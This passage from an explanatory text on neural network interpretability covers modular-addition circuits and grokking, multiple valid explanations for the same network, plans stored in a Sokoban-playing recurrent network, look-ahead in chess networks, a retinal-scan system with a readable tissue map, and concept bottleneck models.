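The team first noticed a periodic pattern in the network. A Fourier transform breaks a list of numbers down into waves of different frequencies. When the team applied it to the embedding weights, all but six of the 56 possible frequencies were negligible, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those six. The last weights were even more regular. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced them with an error of less than 0.55%. When the team measured the neurons' activations along these ten directions, they found the cosines and sines of a + b that the algorithm requires, which explained 93% to 98% of the variation.

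This evidence is correlational, so the team also intervened. They removed one frequency at a time from the scores. Removing any of the five key frequencies made the loss much higher, while removing any other did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the already tiny loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

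The last result rules out a second, hidden method that could do the addition by itself. The team also tested the calculation itself, not only the frequencies it uses, by replacing neurons with formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the activation. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

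Four more networks that started from different random weights gave similar results, but each had a different set of three or four key frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows, for a simpler two-layer design, how the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with. It is harder to explain why training arrives at waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) says that earlier work had not fully answered this, because waves can solve the problem without training having to find them.

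### What happened before the jump

Once the team knew the key frequencies, they could check saved copies of the network to see when each part of the algorithm had appeared. One measure was the loss with only the key frequencies kept in the scores. The other was the loss on the training sums with those frequencies removed. Removing them should hardly affect a network that relies on memorised answers, but should make one that relies on the circles fail.

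The measures divided training into three phases. Until about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on these frequencies, although its test results barely changed. Test accuracy jumped only at the end of this gradual process, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded.

The probable cause is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Both methods solve the training sums, but the circles use smaller weights, so weight decay favours them. Without weight decay or something similar, the team's networks did not grok. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. This account predicted two new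 effects, ungrokking and semi-grokking, which experiments then confirmed.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the algorithm exists before grokking, which only sharpens it. The study used simpler networks, and many wrong answers in the training data kept some of them at 0.40% accuracy. The researchers extracted the position of each wave from the weights of these failed networks and used the positions to build idealised models that reached 95.8%. The positions must have come from training, but the researchers supplied the rest of the design from their knowledge of working networks. The result shows that the failed networks contained the right components but not a working algorithm.

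### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether similar networks always learn this algorithm, which they named the Clock. Their networks added numbers on a clock with 59 hours. The Clock requires multiplying a value from a by a value from b, and attention can do this because the proportions in which a head copies information depend on the input. The team trained one ordinary network and one whose heads always copied a and b in equal proportions. The second network also placed numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly, but it used a different method, which the team called the Pizza.

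The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. For 50 and 80 at frequency 14 on the 113-hour clock, the midpoint lies at 19.1 degrees, half of 38.2. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find that line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it. It does this by doubling the angle. This takes no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t, and two rectifier neurons can compute an absolute value, as they did for the distance between two numbers in the earlier example.

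The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and hardly points anywhere. The formula for the score at one frequency shows this:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first factor shrinks that score when a and b are far apart on the circle. For 50 and 80 at frequency 14, the first factor is 0.63.

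To test for this difference, the team measured how independent the right answer's score was of the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary network scored 0.85 and the equal-attention network 0.17. They also reduced the equal-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula 75%. With a single circle, the network got only 32.8% of sums right, and it failed at the distances the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because each circle covered some of the others' gaps.

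The team then trained many networks with attention settings between these two extremes. As attention increased, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, which came at higher attention in wider networks. Some networks may combine both methods. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met the team's strict criterion for arranging numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the team left to analyze in detail later. A researcher who knew only the Clock would have had the wrong explanation, or none, for many networks that add perfectly.

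### The step that nobody had explained

Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Only two of the network's four attention heads multiply, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two just amplify the embeddings. The neurons must therefore compute the products at the remaining frequencies, but it isn't obvious how a rectifier could multiply.

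Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step, though for equal-attention networks on a 59-hour clock rather than for Nanda's own. They found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own offset, an angle φ. It computes cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), sets negative values to zero, and contributes to the score of answer c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, one for each neuron. Calculus gives the exact area, leaving aside the Pizza's first factor:

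∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

This is the Clock's score again, so the neurons approximate a multiplication by adding rectangles. The sums differed from the exact area by 3% to 5%. The team also tried to prove a limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input, because an explanation that only lists inputs and outputs saves no work. The limits they proved were 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the large gap between these limits and the actual errors to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel.

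The account held up in most networks but not all. Of the 151 networks the team trained, 100 had neurons whose main input and output frequencies always matched. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

The team also explained why the Clock formula fitted their main network's final scores better than the Pizza formula did (98% of the variation explained, against 86%), even though the network had no adjustable attention. The network also produced a weaker signal at twice each main frequency, which is strongest exactly where the Pizza is weak. A network can therefore work like a Pizza and produce scores like a Clock. This is a reason for caution about *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compares networks that learned by different training rules. All of them were between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong's distance measure, well on the Clock side, but that measure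 is calculated only from the networks' final scores.

### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a group of equally spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to both groups. This method cannot work exactly for 113, which is prime and so, unlike 91, is not a product of smaller numbers.

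The networks do something similar with looser groups. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, because 8 steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn. A neuron that responds most to 17 responds almost as much to 9 and 25, and a little less to 1 and 33. At frequency 35, the neighbours of 17 are 59 and 88. Each frequency favours a different group, and 17 ranks highest because it belongs to all of them.

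McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, on clocks with prime and composite numbers of hours. They could generally replace first-layer neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the clock size. For a 113-hour clock, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. This is consistent with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found.

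*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that the different designs compute the same geometric map through different intermediate values. Both accounts may be right, but the Clock and the Pizza would still differ. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. An engineer still needs to know which version a slightly damaged network uses to predict which sums it will get wrong, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite points.

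### Many explanations for one network

The Clock and the Pizza occur in different networks, or at least in different parts of one. A more serious problem arises if several explanations fit the same network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

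One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Researchers using this approach tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had about 536 complete readings on average, for a total of some 45,500.

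Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". These give the same results but use different intermediate values. The team tested both algorithms by intervening on the activations supposed to hold those values. Both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements. Most of the 45,702 explanations contradict one another, since they assign different operations to the same neurons or put the same algorithm in different places.

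As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

An explanation of the addition network has to fit 113 scores for each of 12,769 sums, whereas XOR has only four possible inputs, so almost any reading of an XOR network has few chances to fail. The XOR result therefore doesn't imply that the addition network has thousands of equally good explanations. The team did find 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, but that part had only a few neurons. Their results do show that passing an intervention test doesn't prove an explanation is the only one, and preferring the smallest circuit did not single one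 out. The team suggests that having more than one explanation may not matter if people want explanations only to predict or control a network.

Work from 2026 has taken the question to other networks:

- *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that kept track of whether a sequence had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate. The smallest set of units that carried this information had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.
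- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in ready-made language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident.
- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a mathematical proof that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, and traces this to superposition.

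The researcher's method also affects what they find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that if two parts of a network can each do a job alone, damaging one reveals nothing, but restoring either one to a damaged network reveals both. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst could reasonably make and found that the evidence for a circuit changed with them.

### Why this is hard to repeat at scale

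A programmer could write this addition program in one line, but Nanda and colleagues say that analysing the network's version took a lot of manual work. They also say that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task.

The team's greatest advantage was that the mathematics already existed. When they saw waves in the weights, they could recognise the formulas for adding angles and predict what the remaining layers should contain. They could also check every possible input. By contrast, even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white picture has more than 10³⁰ possible versions, too many to check, and for most pictures nobody has a formula for the right answer. The methods have carried over to quite different networks, but on the same task. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry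 in a network that generates images.

Understanding the mathematics of a task doesn't guarantee the right explanation of the network either. McCracken and colleagues describe how researchers moved on from addition to permutations, the ways of reordering a list, which mathematicians also understand thoroughly. One team generalised the Clock and concluded that networks combine permutations in much the same way as they combine angles. A second team took apart networks trained under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, based on groups like those in the Chinese remainder theorem.

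## A puzzle-playing network whose plan can be read in its memory

Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, has no known formula for its solution, unlike modular addition, but people know that a plan, meaning a sequence of future moves, would be a useful intermediate result. Several teams have looked for plans inside a network of about 1.29 million weights that plays the game. The network learned by trial and error, and nobody programmed a planner into it, but its memory contains a map of the pushes it is going to make. Changing the map often changes the pushes.

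### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of walls and floor and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward, and the player cannot pull boxes. If a box ends up in a corner that is not a target, it stays there and the level is lost. The standard levels measure 10 by 10 squares, with walls around the edge, and have four boxes and four targets.

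In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained networks to play by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries moves and training makes those that led to more reward more likely. Finishing a level earned 10 points, putting a box on a target earned 1, taking it off lost 1, and every move carried a small penalty. For each move, the network only had to produce a probability for each direction and an estimate of the reward to come. Unlike some game programs, such as MuZero, it had no explicit model of how moves change the game and no search procedure to test sequences of moves on such a model.

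The team called their design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers run one after another, and the whole stack runs three times before each move, giving nine stages of computation. Each run of the stack is called a tick. Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board. Each of these numbers, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels in total.

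To update a square, a layer uses the values at that square and its eight neighbours. It multiplies them by a kernel, a small grid of weights that is the same everywhere on the board. (It also receives a summary of the whole board.) The kernels produce four values, called gates, for each square and channel. The layer then computes:

new cell value = f × old cell value + i × j

output = o × tanh(new cell value)

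Here f, i, j and o are the gates, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The cell values and the outputs carry over to the next tick and the next move, and together they form the hidden state, which is the network's working memory. Because the network receives the whole board before every move, it can use this memory for unfinished computation instead of keeping track of the boxes.

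After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large network without memory solved 96%, and one whose memory was a flat list instead of a set of maps solved 74%. Making the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels raised the network's solve rate by about 5%, even though nothing on the board changed during this time. A simpler network with a flat memory did not improve.

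Guez and colleagues took these results as signs of planning, but they deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone. A network with many learned rules of thumb might behave the same way.

### An arrow for every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a network of the same design. They guessed that a plan would consist of facts about single squares, and looked for two concepts. The first was the direction from which the player would next step onto a square, and the second was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

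The team generated the labels automatically by letting the network play each level to the end and then working backwards to see what had happened on each square. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. A probe for one square read only the 32 cell values that one layer stored for that square, so it had just 160 weights. For comparison, the team trained other probes on the picture of the board.

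Probes that read the memory did far better than probes that read the board, so the network had worked out something about its future moves that a simple probe could not work out from the board. Letting a probe also read the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the information about a square was stored at that square.

When the team drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a gap or a mistake. The paths grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a path changed course after reaching an obstacle, or shifted to a different target. When the team held the player still for five steps, the arrows predicted what the player later did with steadily increasing accuracy.

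To test whether the network used these arrows, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction for the arrow pointing along it. In 200 levels the player had to choose a route to walk, and in another 200 it had to choose a route for pushing a box. The table shows the share of levels that the network then solved by the long route, and the share when random directions of similar size were added instead.

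| Layer changed | Walking, probe | Walking, random | Pushing, probe | Pushing, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often for walking, though some worked much more often than others. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can make the player leave it. The pushing results for layer 3 are more convincing, because random changes there had almost no effect. In the examples the researchers drew, the network also filled in the rest of the long route after they had marked only its first square.

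### Fifty steps ahead

The levels in that experiment were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did similar work at the same time on the hardest standard levels. Their probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86.4%, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

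The team then edited the memory to change the direction of single pushes, and the network followed the edit 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box, so the team also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. That figure was 82.5%. For edits to the player's steps, the two figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

Those low figures seem to contradict Bush and colleagues' success in redirecting the player. A likely explanation, from a later study by the same group, is that the player's stored route matters only when the player is not pushing a box. In the handmade walking levels, the player chose its route while walking freely, but on the hard levels the team had not separated walking from pushing.

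Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. They collected 13,702 of these cycles and found that most began in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can still make the level unsolvable. When a cycle began, the plan in memory was worse than at comparable moments in other games, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%. The plan then improved faster, by 0.96 percentage points per step against 0.60.

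This suggested that the network had learned to walk in circles to get more time to compute. The team tested the idea in three ways:

- They made the player stand still for six steps at the start, which removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- They replaced individual cycles with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.
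- They trained new networks that could choose to stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper this was, the more often the networks did it instead of walking in circles.

Some cycles may still be accidents, since the plan didn't always improve faster during them. But the tests are good evidence that most cycles serve a purpose, which would have been hard to find just by watching the network play.

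Experiments by Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) fit this account. The experiments used newly trained Sokoban networks that ran their layers only once per move. Bush and colleagues' probes showed that a four-layer network had a more complete plan at first than a two-layer network, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. Both played almost equally well. A network can therefore spread its planning over several moves if its memory carries the unfinished plan from one move to the next.

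### Channels that hold the plan

A probe combines many channels, so it can show that a plan is present without showing how the network stores or builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of their network by hand and found that many could be read directly.

| Type of channel | Number | Meaning of a strong value on a square |
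|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box here will move in the channel's direction |
| Player movement | 10 | The player will move from here in the channel's direction |
| Combined | 29 | Mixes several directions |
| Next move | 8 | The player's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The team calls the first three types path channels. Unlike the neurons in the earlier example of superposition, a single channel often has a clear meaning, although several channels share the same meaning. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes for one square, such as a push to the right now and a push down by another box later. The maps are shifted by up to two squares from the real board, so the team had to correct for this before the arrows lined up.

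The network turns this plan into a move in stages. The player has to stand behind a box to push it, so the player channels copy the box channels with a shift of one square. They also include the player's route to the box. Other channels then pick out the entry at the player's current position and spread it across the whole board, where the last part of the network reads it.

To check the labels, the team erased the information selected channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-term plan, but not all the useful information.

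The team also edited channels to change the player's next move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, only slightly better than the 82.5% for the earlier probe. The gain was much larger for the player channels, from 20.7% to 53.2%. Editing the channels that spread the next move across the board worked 99.7% of the time, but they hold a decision that the network has already made, so this result is weak evidence about planning.

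### One plan on a small board

The kernels show how the plan grows. Some mark squares next to boxes and targets as possible starting points. Plan extension kernels continue a path by one square, either forwards in the direction of a push or backwards to where the box would have come from. Kernels that continue straight have larger weights than kernels that turn, so paths turn mainly when they cannot continue straight. A third kind lets the strongest direction at a square suppress the others.

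A small invented board shows how these parts work together. It has one box, one target and one wall in the way:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | |
| **2** | | box | | |
| **3** | | | | |
| **4** | | | wall | target |

More walls surround the board. The box has to move two squares right and two squares down. Only two channels matter here, one for pushes right and one for pushes down, though the real network has several of each.

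1. The network marks b2, the box's square, in both channels. It also marks d3 in the "down" channel, because a push down from d3 would put a box on the target.
2. The paths grow. The forward kernels extend the "down" path from b2 to b3, and the backward kernels extend the target's path from d3 to d2. At b2, "down" happens to be slightly stronger, so it suppresses "right".
3. After b3 the box would reach b4, at the bottom of the board. The path turns and marks b4 in the "right" channel. The next square is c4, the wall, which has a negative value.
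4. The backward kernels, which normally carry positive values, now carry this negative value from c4 to b4 and on to b3 and b2. "Down" weakens at b2 and stops suppressing "right".
5. The "right" path grows from b2 to c2 and on to d2. There it meets the path that came back from the target. The plan is now complete: right, right, down, down.

The same kernels that extend a path also erase it if they receive a negative value, so the network needs no separate part to detect a dead end and trigger backtracking.

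Taufeeque and colleagues documented this kind of backtracking on a much larger level of 20 by 20 squares, where the path that failed had started from the target. When they changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, the path no longer retreated, and the network planned a push straight through the wall. In tests on cases from 512 levels, changing the sign stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as the competition between directions, which may explain the difference.

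Knowing the mechanism also helped the team fix a failure. The network could solve zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones because the values faded as the path got longer. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 allowed it to solve levels of up to 25 by 25, though larger factors could make the values chaotic. For boards larger than 10 by 10, the team had to replace the last part of the network with a probe that chose the move.

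### Whether this is planning

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Their interventions are good evidence that the plans influence what the agent does. Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mostly from examples of paths that changed course.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more strictly: a system had to produce several plans, compare their predicted outcomes and choose the plan with the highest value. They could not find a value for each plan in the network's memory, and they concluded with low confidence that the network did not search in this sense.

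The team's 2025 results showed that, on a level with two equally good routes, both routes appeared in the memory at once and then one suppressed the other. When the team removed the kernels through which the two directions competed, both routes stayed active. So the network holds competing plans and chooses between them, but it doesn't choose by comparing their expected rewards.

The network usually ends up with a short plan because a short route normally reaches the target first, not because the network measures its length. The team showed this by filling the memory with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, although every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one.

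Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path works as a kind of value, and that the network is therefore a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether the label fits depends on how closely a value must resemble expected reward. The mechanism itself is less open to dispute. It implies that the network can choose a worse route if that route has a head start, which we would not expect from the word "planning" alone.

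### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. The network sometimes pushes one box for a few steps, then another, then the first again to shorten the player's route, and they cannot explain what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

The labels are approximate too. The team tried to predict each channel's values from the objects on the board and the future moves of the player and boxes. The average correlation was 0.66 for box channels and 0.51 for player channels. The method could not capture some things the channels are known to hold, such as routes the network considered and rejected, so the true match may be better. But reading the channels as plain arrows still misses some of what they contain.

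The team trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found path channels and plan extension kernels in all of them, and the competition between directions in most, so the main structures do not depend on one training run. They did not examine other designs in this way. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without a recurrent memory, but that doesn't show that the network plans with the same kernels.

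### Why this case was favourable

The network's memory is laid out like the board, whereas a language model's memory has no comparable map of its subject matter. A researcher who finds a strong value at b2 therefore knows that it concerns b2, and only has to work out what it represents about that square. Because the network applies the same kernels at every square, an explanation for one square also covers the rest.

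Guez and colleagues chose this layout because it suits puzzles on a grid and performed better than a flat memory, not to make the network readable. Transparency therefore didn't reduce accuracy here, but that has more to do with grid puzzles than with neural networks in general. The researchers could also get labels simply by letting the network finish a level and seeing what it did, and they could build any level they needed for a test.

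This work mainly required expert labour. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested how much of it AI systems could do. They gave teams of language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them the earlier paper or giving them internet access. Du and Chung had divided the work of Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and the agents rediscovered 75.8% of these on average. The agents did better at probing for concepts than at interventions, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. Bush and colleagues' paper had come out in April 2025, so the language models may have seen it in training, and the result may overstate what they could find unaided.

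### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test because the pieces move in many different ways and an opponent replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They chose tactical puzzles with one clearly best line of play, which are hard to solve without considering later moves. They replaced activations at individual squares and measured the effect on the network's chosen move. The effect was unusually large at squares where pieces would land in later moves. Removing a single connection that carried information between two squares also made the network much less likely to choose the right move.

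This is causal evidence that the network uses information about future moves. However, the team did not work out the algorithm, and they tested only one line of play at a time, so they could not tell whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

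Even if a network looks ahead, something else may determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The paper argues that learned priors, the network's general preferences for certain moves, can override look-ahead. In Sokoban, by contrast, researchers have traced the plan to the channels that determine the next move.

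The Sokoban researchers looked for concepts they already had in mind, such as "push this box left", so they would have missed a useful concept that no person had thought of. In a 2025 PNAS study, Lisa Schut and colleagues instead extracted concepts from AlphaZero, another chess program, and taught them to grandmasters. Teaching can show that people are able to learn such a concept but, as with the differences between male and female retinas, it can't show that the network relies on it.

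## An eye-scan system with a readable stage in the middle

The Sokoban researchers had to search a finished network to find its plan. Engineers can avoid that search by choosing an intermediate result in advance and training the system to produce it in a form people can read. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, built at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system maps the tissue in an eye scan, then uses only that map to recommend how soon the patient should see a specialist.

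### Two networks joined by a map

The scans come from optical coherence tomography, which resembles ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound. Each scan shows a block of tissue around the macula, 6 mm wide, 6 mm long and 2.3 mm deep, in 128 slices.

A mapping network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which include normal tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. The team trained it on 877 scans, with only about three slices of each scan labelled by hand. In total, this took about as much work as labelling 21 whole scans.

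A referral network receives only the map, not the scan. It estimates the probability of various diagnoses and chooses one of the hospital's four categories: urgent, semi-urgent, routine, or observation only. The team trained it on 14,884 maps that the mapping network had made from scans of 7,621 patients. They trained five versions of each network and combined the results.

They then tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to determine the right referral for each. The system was wrong in 5.5% of cases. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The two best specialists were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases, and the other six experts did significantly worse than the system. When the experts could also use a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight came close to the system's performance. The system never recommended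 only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

De Fauw and colleagues also trained networks to go straight from the scan to the referral, with no map in between. These networks also had an error rate of 5.5%. The readable stage therefore did not reduce accuracy, and the main extra work it required was the colouring.

### What a doctor can check

A doctor can compare the map with the scan, slice by slice, and see whether the system has mistaken one tissue for another. The team's viewer also displays the thickness and volume of each type of tissue. The doctor can see a map from each of the five mapping networks. These maps agree where the image is clear and differ where it is ambiguous, which is useful in difficult cases. Such cases are common. Even with all the information, the eight experts all agreed on only 63.5% of patients.

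The referral network's only input is the map, so the referral must depend on it. If the map is wrong, the doctor knows that the network worked from wrong information. In an ordinary network, researchers would need probes and interventions to establish that an intermediate result affects the output.

A doctor can inspect the map that passes between the two networks, but both networks are still black boxes inside. The map shows that the mapping network labelled a patch as fluid, but not why it did so, or which parts of the map led the referral network to output "urgent". Because the map is a three-dimensional picture rather than a short list of findings, the referral network could be relying on the amount of fluid, its position or some detail of its outline.

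The map may also leave out important details, because each point gets only one label. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that other uses, such as work on glaucoma or dementia, may need a map with more information.

### Changing the scanner

Splitting the system in two has a practical advantage because only the mapping network has to handle differences between scanners. The referral network just has to recognize diseases on a map.

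The team tested this with scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine. At first, the system got 46.6% of referrals wrong. The mapping networks mapped extra layers of retina in the unfamiliar images, and their five maps differed so widely that a doctor would have seen something was wrong. The team then added 152 partly coloured scans from the new machine and retrained only the mapping networks. The error rate fell to 3.4% without any new diagnoses or changes to the referral networks.

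That is four mistakes in 116 patients, so the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. It is also good evidence that the referral networks learned about disease rather than about one machine's images. A single network trained on scans and referrals would probably have needed new scans with known diagnoses.

### Concept bottleneck models

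Doctors often explain a diagnosis with a few named findings instead of a map. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a general method for building networks that do the same. One function, g, predicts a list of concepts from the input x. Another function, f, predicts the label from those concepts:

predicted concepts = g(x)

predicted label = f(g(x))

To build such a model, engineers take an ordinary network, change one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and train each neuron to match its concept. This requires training examples on which people have marked the concepts as well as the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

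- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, while f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The two meet only after training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together, and training minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. At zero, the model is an ordinary network.

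They tried these on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that described bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Knees: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
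| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For knees, using the concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. For birds, the concepts reduced accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Another network, which learned the bird attributes as a side task but did not have to base its answer on them, was wrong in only 16.2% of cases. The loss therefore came from forcing all the information through the attributes, not from learning them.

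The concept labels are not fully reliable. A single radiologist assessed most of the knee findings. The team dropped eight other findings, including cysts, because they were rare and including them made the grading worse. Untrained internet workers had labelled the birds, and the team resolved their disagreements by giving every bird of a species the same attributes.

### Correcting one concept

A user can overrule a concept bottleneck model by changing the score of one of its concepts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model scores three concepts from 0 to 3, and f computes severity as 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.2 × hardening, rounded to the nearest grade.

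| | Narrowing | Bone spurs | Hardening | Severity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| After correction | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

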